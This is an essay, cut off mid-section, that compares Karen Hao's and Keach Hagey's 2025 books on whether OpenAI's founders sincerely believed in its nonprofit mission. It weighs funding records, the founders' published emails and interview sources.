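# What Karen Hao's and Keach Hagey's 2025 books conclude about OpenAI's founding motives

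## The two books, their sources and the events they describe

A group of entrepreneurs and researchers founded OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in late 2015. They included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator; Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla; Greg Brockman, later OpenAI's president; and Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist. Their stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners to receive profits, and the founders said this would free them from having to earn a financial return.

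Within four years of its founding, OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary. By January 2026 its main business was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The original nonprofit still controlled it and held a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. People have disputed for years whether the founders meant what they said in 2015, and two journalists took up the question in books both published on 20 May 2025.

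Karen Hao covered AI for MIT Technology Review and later American and Chinese technology companies for The Wall Street Journal. In *Empire of AI*, she tells the inside story of OpenAI as part of a larger argument that the leading AI companies behave like colonial empires, taking land, data, water and cheap labour while claiming to bring progress to everyone. Much of her reporting comes from far outside Silicon Valley, including interviews with Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI's filters. She concludes that the idealism of OpenAI's founding served a bid to lead the field.

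Keach Hagey is a Wall Street Journal reporter who has mostly written about the media business. Her previous book followed the media owner Sumner Redstone's fight to keep control of Viacom and CBS, according to the podcast Keen On America. *The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025) is a biography of Altman, from his childhood in St. Louis through his first start-up, the location-sharing company Loopt, to Y Combinator and OpenAI. Hagey portrays him as a gifted persuader who secured Musk's money and then gradually gained control of OpenAI.

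### From the founding to the capped-profit company

Both authors work from the same outline of events:

- Late 2015: the founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit, with a funding commitment of $1 billion.
- 2017: they conclude that AGI will cost far more than they had planned for, discuss a for-profit company, and fall out over who would control it.
- Late February 2018: Musk leaves.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its charter, a short statement of principles that restates the mission and defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
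- 2019: OpenAI creates a capped-profit company, a subsidiary whose investors can earn returns only up to a set multiple of what they put in, under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invests $1 billion.

Of the two $1 billion sums in this list, Microsoft's was an investment, while the 2015 figure was a pledge, most of which was never paid. Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), which published some of the founders' emails after Musk sued. Musk told them that such a small number would sound hopeless, proposed announcing $1 billion, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. The named backers included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon, Infosys and YC Research, a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator. Tax filings described by the technology site TechStory show donations of only $133.2 million from the founding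 through 2021, about 13% of the pledge. YC Research gave nothing, and Altman lent $3.75 million and later forgave the loan.

Accounts differ on how much of this came from Musk. OpenAI put his total at less than $45 million, with more than $90 million from other donors. Musk had earlier claimed $100 million, and then $50 million. He conceded under oath in 2026 that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars, and put his actual contribution at $38 million, as The Verge reported in *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). OpenAI's figure is an upper limit, so it does not contradict his testimony. If other donors gave more than $90 million of the $133.2 million in the tax filings, Musk gave at most about $43 million, which puts his share between 28% and 33%.

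Musk's share of the funding was much larger at the start, which explains a good deal of his leverage. Brockman's notes of a November 2017 conversation, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk saying that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. Musk testified that he gave $5 million a quarter and for a time also paid $3 million a year in rent for the main office (*After I received these reassurances*, 2026). He suspended the quarterly payments during the 2017 dispute. According to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026), Altman told the court that this left OpenAI running "on a shoestring" and that it raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million. Foundations linked to Hoffman and to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz were among the main donors that year.

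These sums matter to the argument about motives because OpenAI's leaders say the need for money led them to move beyond a pure nonprofit. A bad year of fundraising partly supports their account, since it shows that donors were not going to supply billions. But it doesn't establish what the founders expected in 2015, when they announced a billion dollars that they did not have.

### How each author gathered her material

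Hao's book draws on about 300 interviews with around 260 people, as well as correspondence and documents. Justin Hendrix, editor of the website Tech Policy Press, read the book's own tally back to her in an interview (Hendrix, 2025, *Decolonizing the Future*). About 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI staff, and another 40 or so had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI. Later accounts often misreport these numbers. Big Think, for example, describes all 260 as employed by OpenAI or close to it, but only about a third were current or former staff. The rest of her sources suit a book about an industry and its effects, but most of them would have had nothing to tell her about the few people who founded OpenAI in 2015.

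According to her publisher, Hagey did more than 250 interviews, some with relatives, friends and former teachers of Altman's and others with people who had worked with him or invested in his companies. She also spent hours with Altman himself. The book's British page credits her with "more than two hundred interviews". Both figures count interviews, so they aren't comparable to Hao's 260, which counts people. Hao conducted somewhat more interviews than Hagey, but far more of Hagey's were about Altman.

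The larger difference is in access to OpenAI. In 2019 Hao spent three days inside the company for a magazine profile, a visit she described in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, a public conversation with the journalist Carole Cadwalladr (2026). She had expected openness from a nonprofit that advertised it, but found that staff controlled whom she could meet and what she could see. Early in her first meeting she asked Brockman and Sutskever why anyone should spend billions on this problem in particular, and she recalled that Brockman paused for around 12 seconds. Her profile argued that OpenAI's public story had drifted far from its conduct. OpenAI then stopped giving her interviews and did not cooperate with the book. NPR (2025) noted on publication day that Altman had given her no interview for it.

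The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* reviewed both books. It called Hagey's "the authorised version", though "no hagiography", and said that Hao's exclusion gave her account more bite. That seems fair as a judgement of tone, but the trade-off between access and exclusion is less simple on the narrower question of what the founders wanted.

Hagey could question Altman directly, and could talk to relatives and old friends who might have refused a hostile writer. But Altman's account of his own motives, given ten years later and with his reputation at stake, especially needs checking against other sources. For example, he told her that as a child he already believed computers would one day learn to think. If true, this would suggest that his interest in AGI long predates any money in it, but the claim rests on his own memory. The AI newsletter Transformer's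 *Book Review* found Hagey sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, notably over the non-disclosure agreements that caused a scandal at OpenAI.

Hao had no obligation to Altman, and her 90 OpenAI sources gave her plenty of material that he would not have offered. She told Hendrix that some of the people she spoke to love him and some hate him. But she did not have Altman's answer, so she had to infer his intentions from his actions and his colleagues' interpretations of them. Many of those colleagues joined after 2015, so they can only have known about the founding secondhand. Hao's quarrel with OpenAI also began years before the book, which some readers may take as a reason for caution. Others may agree with Cadwalladr that being cut off was the best thing that could have happened to her.

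The two books agree on a great deal, and Transformer's review said that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it. However, the review's examples concern Altman's conduct at Loopt and Y Combinator and the episode in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired him and took him back within days. None concerns the founders' motives in 2015. Hao and Hagey also drew on many of the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts, because both may have heard the same story from the same former executive.

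Both authors also had access to the same documents on the quarrel between Musk and Altman. Musk had set out his version in detail in his lawsuit, and OpenAI had published a selection of emails in March 2024, more than a year before either book appeared. Each side released the messages that helped its case. Neither author had Brockman's private notes from 2017, which Musk's lawyers obtained in the lawsuit and both sides were quoting by January 2026. They also didn't have the sworn testimony from the trial of April and May 2026. Readers can now check both books' accounts of the events of 2017 against this evidence.

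### Altman's post and Hao's correction

Shortly before publication, Altman posted on social media that some books about him were coming out and recommended the two he had taken part in, one of which was Hagey's. In an interview with Big Think later that year, Hao said that because there were only three such books, he was in effect telling people not to read hers, and that the post drew a lot of attention to it. She added that OpenAI had not otherwise responded to the book. The post is a fair indication of which author Altman trusted, but by Hao's account it did not identify any mistake in her reporting.

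Hao corrected an error in her book after a reader, Andy Masley, questioned a figure. She had written that a data centre Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population used. WIRED (2025) reported that this was too high by a factor of about 1,000. Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that gave cubic metres as litres, thanked Masley, and changed the text to say that the centre could use slightly more water than the town's roughly 88,000 residents.

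The mistake has no direct bearing on Hao's account of OpenAI's founding, which relies on interviews and correspondence rather than utility statistics. But it shows that a startling figure that suited her argument got into print without a basic plausibility check, a criticism she accepted as fair. This is a reason to look for a second source where her account of 2015 depends on a single document or person, but not to discard what several people told her independently.

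### Three questions about sincerity

"Were the founders sincere?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about OpenAI often slide from one to another.

The question of OpenAI's founding motives can mean whether the founders believed in its mission. That is, did they think AGI was a real prospect, worry about what it might do in the wrong hands, and want its benefits to reach everybody? It can also mean whether they intended the nonprofit form to last or saw it as an arrangement that suited 2015 and that they could replace when it stopped working. Or it can mean whether Altman or Musk wanted control of OpenAI for himself.

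Answering yes to one of these questions settles very little about the others. A founder who honestly believes that AGI could end in catastrophe if Google builds it first may conclude that he is the person who should build it. His wish for control would then come from that belief and would not be evidence against it. He may also believe firmly in the mission and decide that no charity could ever pay for the computers. A founder who cares little for the mission might still defend the nonprofit form because it keeps a rival from owning shares.

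Each question about motive needs different evidence. Public announcements are weak evidence of what a founder believed, because he would have used the same noble language to attract donors and researchers whether or not he meant it. What he wrote privately to a colleague counts for more. On the nonprofit form, timing matters. A plan for a profit-making company would be far more damaging if it dated from 2015 than if it first came up in 2017, after the founders had worked out the cost of computing. For control, the best evidence is what each man asked for when the structure was negotiable: how many shares, how many board seats, and who would be chief executive.

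The conclusions about Altman and Musk may also differ on each count. Musk's lawsuit was largely about the nonprofit form. He argued that his donations bound OpenAI to a charitable purpose, which its leaders then violated. A court could rule on that claim without deciding whether anyone had believed in the mission.

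## Hao's account: idealism that served a bid to lead the field

Hao argues that OpenAI's founders wanted to lead the development of AI, and that the mission gave them a moral reason to do so and helped them attract people and money. Her argument holds even if they were honest, since a founder who sincerely feared Google could come to see whatever kept him ahead of it as good for humanity.

### Fear of Google and DeepMind

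Hao opens her first chapter with a private dinner that Altman hosted in the summer of 2015, then explains the fears that brought Musk to it. *Book excerpt* (Hao, 2025) traces them to two conversations. Soon after they met in 2012, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of the London AI lab DeepMind, told Musk that an AI more intelligent than people might threaten humanity, and that a colony on Mars would be no refuge because the AI would follow. Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on it. At his birthday party in 2013, Musk argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who saw AI surpassing humans as the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "specist" for objecting.

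Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk later called himself the "prime mover behind OpenAI" and said his discussions with Page had led to its creation (Fortune, 2023). Altman also named Google as the company to beat when he first proposed the project to Musk.

Few people would dispute this part of Hao's account, because the founders said much of it themselves. The disagreement is over whether Musk wanted to beat Google because he feared a catastrophe, or already wanted to beat Google and found a respectable reason in the risk of one. Hao thinks fear and rivalry both played a part from the start.

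### The nonprofit form as a way to recruit

In 2015 Google already employed many of the best AI researchers and could pay them more than a new laboratory could. Hao said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that Altman chose the nonprofit form because he was late to the field and could not compete on capital, so he needed another way to attract researchers and public goodwill. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* likewise summarises Hao as arguing that OpenAI competed on mission instead of salary, which appealed to researchers who wanted to do more than improve advertising.

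The founders' emails confirm that recruitment was a constant concern. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit and in OpenAI's replies to it. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that the launch announcement mainly had to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group, which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk was blunter on 8 December, three days before the launch: "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his draft of the announcement, he admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter more to the best people.

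Some of the recruits did accept less than they could have earned elsewhere. Brockman noted in February 2016 that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI had first offered each member of the founding team $175,000. But the founders did not rely on idealism alone. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits large counteroffers, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay. The next day they added $100,000 to each recruit's pay and asked the recruits to promise to ignore other offers. The founding team also received a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. OpenAI couldn't match the largest offers, but it did not always offer less than its rivals. DeepMind had offered John Schulman, another founding researcher, $250,000 a year in total, which was less than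 his new salary at OpenAI.

The founders advertised the nonprofit form to recruits, but this does not show that they adopted it in order to recruit. Founders who sincerely wanted a nonprofit would also have advertised it. Musk's remark about attracting talent was about the announcement and Brockman's was about its wording, and neither man was explaining why OpenAI should be a nonprofit.

Two other messages in the archive deal with the legal form. When Altman first wrote to Musk in May 2015, he proposed "some sort of nonprofit" so that the technology would belong to the world. In the same sentence, he said the researchers should get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. So he was not offering the nonprofit form as a substitute for high pay, though he wanted to win Musk over and may have picked a reason Musk would like.

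Musk's reply to a later plan is harder to fit into Hao's account. On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, he told Altman that the structure didn't seem optimal and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders). He objected that paying people a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives. If the founders had chosen the nonprofit form to win researchers from Google, it is odd that Musk was ready to give it up just before they needed it.

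The emails support a weaker claim than Hao's: the founders knew that being a nonprofit would help them recruit, and they made full use of it. Recruiting may have been Altman's main reason for choosing a nonprofit, but Hao did not interview him for the book and so could not ask. Her explanation of his choice is an inference, though she sometimes presents it as fact.

### Sutskever's email on openness

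Hao has better evidence about openness, OpenAI's other great attraction for researchers. Her main evidence is an email from Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman, in which he wrote that it would make sense to share less as AI came nearer. He explained that the company's name meant everyone would benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

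Sutskever sent the email on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch of 11 December 2015, and the only reply in the published thread is Musk's. The date matters because if the founders had agreed before the launch, they would have announced a policy of openness that they had already decided to drop. One reader's published notes on Hao's book place the agreement before the launch and include Altman in it, but Hao herself gives the right year in her closing chapter. The technical writer Tom Johnson quotes the passage in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*.

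The correct date does not fully clear the founders, because they had some of their reservations before then. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which not to, and Musk agreed. In November Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. But the draft announcement that Altman and Musk exchanged in December described spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible".

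In his email, Sutskever gave safety as the reason for becoming less open later and did not mention profit. Someone unnamed in the archive had sent Musk a blog post arguing that it was dangerous to give AI research away. Sutskever agreed that in a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable, an unscrupulous person with enough computers could use published research to build an unsafe system before anyone built a safe one.

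However, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". In the founders' early emails, this is the closest any of them came to stating the motive that Hao attributes to them. When OpenAI quoted the email in its 2024 reply to Musk's lawsuit, it ended the quotation just before this clause. The full sentence shows that at least one founder saw openness as partly a recruiting policy and expected it to end. It doesn't show that he saw the nonprofit form the same way, because he didn't mention it.

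The founders were soon willing to disclose their reservations about openness. In March 2016 a fact-checker from WIRED asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that doing so was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the answer, which gave the safety reason but did not mention recruitment.

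### From researchers to computing power

Hao argues that once OpenAI had its researchers, it was short of computing power rather than talent, and the founders changed the organisation in response. The emails support this order of events. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, which came from top people. He thought large computer clusters were well worth having but played "a less important role". By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019.

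OpenAI tells nearly the same story in its own defence, saying that a discovery left it no choice. Hao argues that OpenAI chose to pursue AGI by training ever larger systems on ever more data, which she calls a "brute force" approach. In a May 2026 interview reposted in Prophecy Update's *Karen Hao* (2026), she said it was hard to overstate how extreme this seemed to scientists at the time. Many researchers were then using small, carefully chosen datasets for particular tasks, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. On this view, OpenAI needed billions because it wanted to be first along one particular route, and a laboratory whose only aim was to benefit humanity could have chosen a cheaper one.

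This is the most persuasive part of Hao's case. It explains why a charity would transform itself rather than do more modest research, without supposing that anyone planned the change in 2015. But Sutskever and Brockman's choice shows only how much they cared about being first, not whether they cared out of ambition or belief. If they thought Google would build AGI by the expensive route anyway, then staying small meant leaving AGI to Google, which they had founded OpenAI to prevent.

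Hao also argues that the mission outlived each of the policies that first gave it meaning. In the closing chapter she lists what OpenAI has said the mission required:

- 2015: a nonprofit that shared its research.
- 2016: sharing the benefits of AI but not necessarily the science.
- 2018 and 2019: a capped-profit structure that could raise large sums.
- 2020: keeping the model private and selling access to it.
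- 2022: releasing products quickly, including ChatGPT.
- 2024: giving people capable AI tools free or at a good price.

Hao concludes that the mission still rallies talented people around a grand ambition and is vague enough for whoever controls OpenAI to reinterpret it at will. In the prologue, reprinted in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* (Hao), she calls AGI "largely rhetorical" by now, an excuse for seeking more wealth and power.

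The list is good evidence that the mission did little to constrain OpenAI's leaders. It is weaker evidence about what they believed in 2015, since people who keep the same goal often change their methods when they learn what it requires. The entry for 2016 also overstates the change, because Altman had brought up the limits of open-sourcing before the launch.

### The visit of 2019

Hao formed her first doubts at OpenAI's San Francisco office in August 2019, about two weeks after Microsoft announced its investment. Brockman told her that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access, but staff accompanied her everywhere and kept her away from certain floors and meetings. The researchers she spoke to seemed nervous about saying something they shouldn't. She later learned that a security guard had her photograph in case she appeared without permission, and that managers had warned employees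 on Slack against talking to her without approval.

According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Hao's book, Brockman and Sutskever told her in interviews that AGI could help with climate change and medicine, where the problems were too complex for people to solve unaided. She asked why this needed AGI when existing AI was already useful in both fields, and she found their answers evasive. When asked how OpenAI would distribute the benefits, Brockman compared AGI to fire, cars and the internet, but he had no worked-out plan. He did not regard the new corporate structure as a betrayal of the mission and thought the real danger was falling behind.

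After Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI, Musk said publicly that the company should be more open. Altman wrote to employees that she had identified a real disconnect between how people saw OpenAI and how it operated, but he focused on improving the message and finding out who had talked to her.

Hao saw OpenAI in 2019, when it was nearly four years old and had just taken a billion dollars from Microsoft. We can't infer from its secrecy then what five or ten people intended at the end of 2015. Brockman's answers are more useful. A cynical founder would probably have prepared a better explanation of how everyone would benefit, since a reporter would ask that first. Brockman's vagueness suggests that he believed strongly in AGI and had thought much harder about reaching it than about sharing it.

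### Altman's honesty and Musk's rivalry

In a passage quoted by Transformer, Hao writes that Altman manipulated and lied to people "so habitually that at times he said things" he didn't seem to believe himself. Several senior executives described his behaviour to others as abuse and manipulation. *Gods and Demons*, the tenth chapter of Hao's 2025 book, gives the view of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Amodei objected that Altman wasn't open about the Microsoft deal and that he told people what they wanted to hear, which they discovered too late. Because Amodei thought AI might devastate civilisation, he saw this behaviour as a danger to humanity.

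Amodei had his own reasons to think badly of Altman, and Hao notes that Anthropic benefited from presenting itself as the more principled company. But so many colleagues made similar complaints that his rivalry can't explain them all. It is less clear what the complaints imply about 2015. Hao writes that Altman seemed to mirror Musk's views on AI to win his trust, but she takes this description from Musk's lawsuit.

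Hao's own reporting also leaves Altman's beliefs open. According to Johnson, none of the more than 90 people Hao asked could say for certain what Altman believes, because he seems to agree with whomever he is talking to. This is a serious charge against his honesty, but it also makes it hard to conclude that he privately disbelieved in the mission, since someone who misleads people about a project may still believe in it.

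Hao finds Musk's motives easier to discern. His fear looks genuine, because he expressed it both in private and in public. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be very bad news. But he always tied his fear to a competitor, and his remedy was to beat that competitor.

Musk showed both sides at the February 2018 staff meeting where he announced that he was leaving. The fullest account comes from the 2026 trial, where Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury that Musk gave a conflict of interest as his reason, because Tesla would soon be competing with OpenAI for engineers. Musk also seemed determined to pursue AGI quickly in case another company got there first and misused it. Achiam called this reckless in front of 50 or 60 colleagues, and testified that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass"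 (The American Bazaar, 2026). Achiam was a full-time employee by then, having joined as an intern in September 2017 and become full-time that December, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that Musk remembered the exchange differently. He conceded that he might have said "don't be a jackass" in a friendly way, but denied calling anyone a jackass. She also reported that the company Musk worried about at the meeting was DeepMind. If Achiam's account is right, Musk's fear of an unsafe AGI had become a reason to build one faster, a pattern Hao sees in OpenAI as a whole.

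### Her critics and her change of mind

Reviewers have mostly accepted Hao's facts but objected to her interpretation of them. Benjamin Wallace-Wells found the case against Altman "slightly overheated". Shakeel Hashim, reviewing the book for Transformer, called the reporting "exemplary" but thought the polemic often undermined it. He objected in particular that Hao dismisses AGI because nobody can define intelligence, when most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, depend on what a system can do. Johnson thought that after Hao came up with the comparison with empires, she began arranging details to strengthen it.

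These criticisms matter for the question of motive because a writer who regards AGI as a fantasy will tend to look for another reason why clever people would pursue it, and money and power are the obvious candidates. But the founders could have been sincere about AGI even if they were wrong about it. Hao came to accept part of this. She told Big Think that she had thought talk of AI bringing utopia or extinction was just rhetoric until she met people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing everyone they loved. She compared them to mythmakers who end up believing their own myths. If that happened at OpenAI, even obvious sincerity in later years wouldn't show what the founders believed when they started.

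Hao's view of the founders has also shifted, or at least hardened. In the closing chapter she writes that the mission "may have begun as a sincere stroke of idealism", but has since become a formula for gathering resources and building an empire-like structure of power. In late 2025 she told Big Think that she had originally thought OpenAI started with good intentions and went wrong, but now thought the signs were there from the beginning. Musk and Altman "already had an egotistical motive", she said: they disliked Google's dominance, wanted to dominate in its place, and came up with a good story about why this was right. They then dropped the nonprofit form when it got in the way.

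The two statements are partly compatible. In the book, Hao writes only that the mission may have been sincere, while in the interview she talks about what Musk and Altman wanted for themselves. Someone can believe in a mission and also want the glory of carrying it out. Hao may also have been contrasting her 2025 view with what she thought before her 2019 visit, not with the book.

But in the interview she also called domination "the original goal" and treated the moral case as a story the founders devised to justify it. If that is right, the idealism was secondary from the start, and the book's concession no longer has much force. She cited no new document from 2015 to support this stronger claim. The book's version is easier to defend because it fits both the founders' evident fear of DeepMind and their wish to beat it.

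## Hagey's account: a persuader who won Musk's money and then the organisation

Hagey describes many of the same habits in Altman that Hao does, but she sees them as a salesman's habits. She told Keen On America that persuasion was Altman's greatest skill, and that he relied on it when he founded OpenAI with Musk and again when the two men split. Hagey recounts that when Musk tried to take over OpenAI, Altman beat him by persuading board members that Musk would be too difficult to work with. Altman could have done all this and still believed what he said about AI in 2015.

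### Family, ambition and an early interest in AI

Hagey begins with Altman's father, Jerry, in Chicago in 1983. Jerry worked on affordable housing, and his talent was for finance rather than protest, according to *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, a long summary on Pedro Doria's wiki. He worked with the insurer Aetna and other institutions to finance low-income housing in run-down areas. He wanted to turn a moral cause into deals that banks, companies and city governments could accept.

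Hagey connects this background to Altman's belief that the state should help pay for large technical projects and make sure that more than a few rich people benefit. He admired the Apollo programme as a model for public funding. After 2016, OpenAI failed to win significant government support.

Altman's father had spent years combining charity and profit, which suggests why Altman might not have seen them as opposites, though a father's career is weak evidence of a son's motives. If Altman did not see them as opposites, he may have cared about the mission but much less about the nonprofit form than readers of the 2015 announcement would have assumed.

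There is firmer evidence of Altman's interest in AI. Transformer's review of Hagey's book mentions that at the start of college he supposedly listed what he wanted to work on, with AI first, nuclear energy second and education third. In 2014, after talking to Thiel about DeepMind's progress, he wrote that AI might become the most important technology ever developed. In February 2015 he published essays in which he called superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat and argued for regulation. The essays are stronger evidence than the list or his childhood memories because he published them before OpenAI existed.

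Hagey also portrays Altman as wanting to do something enormous. He turned down an offer of around $150 million from Facebook for Loopt because he hoped to build a large independent company, according to Pedro Doria's wiki. He sold Loopt in 2012 for $43 million. Refusing the Facebook offer suggests that he cared more about scale than about a safe payout, although founders who refuse good offers often just expect better ones.

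In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer looked past the talk of safety and openness and saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" who was willing to risk one of the most coveted jobs in Silicon Valley to build a transformative technology. He asked Altman for "the Sam Altman reason". Altman cited his belief about what building AGI would mean, which he said he had held since before the founding. The two explanations are compatible, because the more important someone thinks AGI will be, the more glory there is in building it. Altman also kept his job running Y Combinator after OpenAI's founding in 2015, and left it only in 2019.

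### The pattern from Loopt

Loopt's app showed people where their friends were, which raised fears about stalking and surveillance. Hagey writes that Altman talked about these fears to anyone who would listen and used them to present Loopt as the company that took safety seriously. He then went to Washington to suggest that lawmakers could regulate the industry early, with Loopt's help. In Transformer, Hashim found the resemblance to OpenAI's later lobbying striking.

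Altman used both the dangers of location sharing and Loopt's precautions against them to sell the product, but the dangers and the precautions were real. Loopt barred users under 14, repeatedly reminded people that they were sharing their location, and moved away from helping them find strangers. Some of the credit belongs to lawyers at the phone company Sprint, who worked with Altman on the rules. This history doesn't establish that his worries about AI were only a sales technique.

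Sincere belief and salesmanship can coexist because much of persuasion is choosing which true thing to tell each person. A founder who fears AI, wants to be famous and needs money can tell a frightened billionaire about the fear and an ambitious researcher about the pay without deceiving either. He becomes dishonest when he makes promises he doesn't intend to keep or gives people accounts that can't all be true.

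Some of Altman's colleagues thought he did cross that line. Much of Loopt's senior management complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true, and about a dozen senior people asked it to replace him as chief executive. According to The Economist, they objected that he pursued his own ideas without telling them. They also disagreed with him about strategy. Some engineers wanted to build on a dependable service that Loopt sold to phone companies, while Altman and his investors wanted a consumer hit. The board backed him.

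Hagey finds the same strengths and complaints at Y Combinator and OpenAI. The pattern is useful for judging the founding because the Loopt episodes came before 2015, so OpenAI's success can't have caused them. But it mostly concerns how Altman treats people who stand in the way of a goal, and gives little indication of whether he believes in the goal.

### Altman's approach to Musk

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk an email with the subject "question". He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the 50 or so best people. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind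 of nonprofit, and that the project comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

The comparison to the Manhattan Project, the American government's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, suggests both urgency and a dangerous rival. It fits poorly with the idea of a technology that belongs to the world, because the project was secret and gave its weapon to one country. Altman was also asking whether a private start-up investor should do what he thought was a job for government.

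Hao and Hagey agree about much of this exchange. Two days after their books came out, they appeared together on the On with Kara Swisher episode *Sam Altman, OpenAI and the Future of Artificial (General) Intelligence* (2025) and discussed how Altman had used OpenAI's nonprofit status to recruit researchers and bring in Musk. They disagree about what motivated the pitch. Hao sees a bid to replace Google at the top of the field, which the moral case helped justify. Hagey sees Altman as a gifted promoter who had a real interest in AI and found in Musk a far richer backer who shared his fears.

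Drawing on Musk's lawsuit, Hao goes further and writes that Altman seemed to mirror Musk's views on AI to win his trust. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, offer some support for this in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. People who talked to Altman at the time told them that he had been optimistic about technology in general but noticed that leading figures in the industry, including Musk, were becoming more apocalyptic. Marantz added that many of the researchers best able to build advanced AI were among the most frightened of it. Altman therefore had a strong reason to sound worried, whether or not he was.

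However, Altman had already sounded worried about AI in public three months before he wrote to Musk, which rules out the simplest version of the accusation, that he made up a fear for the email. A subtler version is still possible, because he may have picked up some of his views from Musk at their regular dinners, where they discussed AI and Google. But people often get sincere beliefs from friends they admire, so Musk's influence wouldn't necessarily mean that Altman was faking his fear.

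The email doesn't read much like an attempt to exploit Musk's fears. It never mentions extinction or explains why anyone would want to stop AI, which suggests that Altman assumed Musk already agreed. Most of it is about who should build AI and how to organise the work. If Altman was tailoring his message, the clearest sign is his mention of Google, whose power over AI already worried Musk.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan in June. He proposed a small, elite team that would create the first AGI for everyone's benefit, and a five-person governing group that included Musk and himself. Researchers' pay would not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to every point, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

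By 20 November the governing group had become a board of directors. According to the email that OpenAI published, Altman, Musk and Sutskever would fill the first three seats and elect two outsiders by majority vote. Altman and Musk would each have had one vote in three, and any two of the three men could have chosen the outsiders over the third's objection. This would have been an odd first step for Altman if he was already planning to take OpenAI away from Musk.

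Altman also had an advantage that did not depend on votes, because he was setting up the laboratory within his own network. The plan's working name was "YC AI", and the researchers were to receive stock in Y Combinator on top of their salaries. Musk's hold on the laboratory depended mainly on his money. Altman had this advantage from the beginning, though he may not have planned to use it against Musk.

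Hagey says less about Musk's sincerity than about Altman's, and her doubts concern a later period. Musk announced a $10 million donation at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, before OpenAI existed, which makes the gift hard to see as a bid for power. But when Hagey discussed his lawsuit with Keen On America in May 2025, she said he was trying to stop OpenAI in its tracks, and warned that his complaint about the abandoned mission was "coming from a competitor". Musk by then owned the rival company xAI. Even if self-interest drove the lawsuit, his donation in 2015 could have been sincere.

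### Why a nonprofit

Hagey has given several explanations for OpenAI's legal form, which imply different intentions on the founders' part. She gave the least flattering in the same Keen On America interview, a day after OpenAI gave up its plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. She thought the founders had tried to have "the aura of altruism" while making a lot of money, and that the idea was perhaps "one step too clever when they set it up in the beginning".

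The remark suggests that the founders wanted both things in 2015. Altman's May email partly supports her, since he offered researchers the rewards of a start-up inside a charity. But those rewards were for staff, and OpenAI had no investors in 2015 who could expect a return. The combination she described did not exist until the capped-profit company of 2019. She seems to have attributed the later arrangement to the founding period, an easy mistake in a live interview about that day's news.

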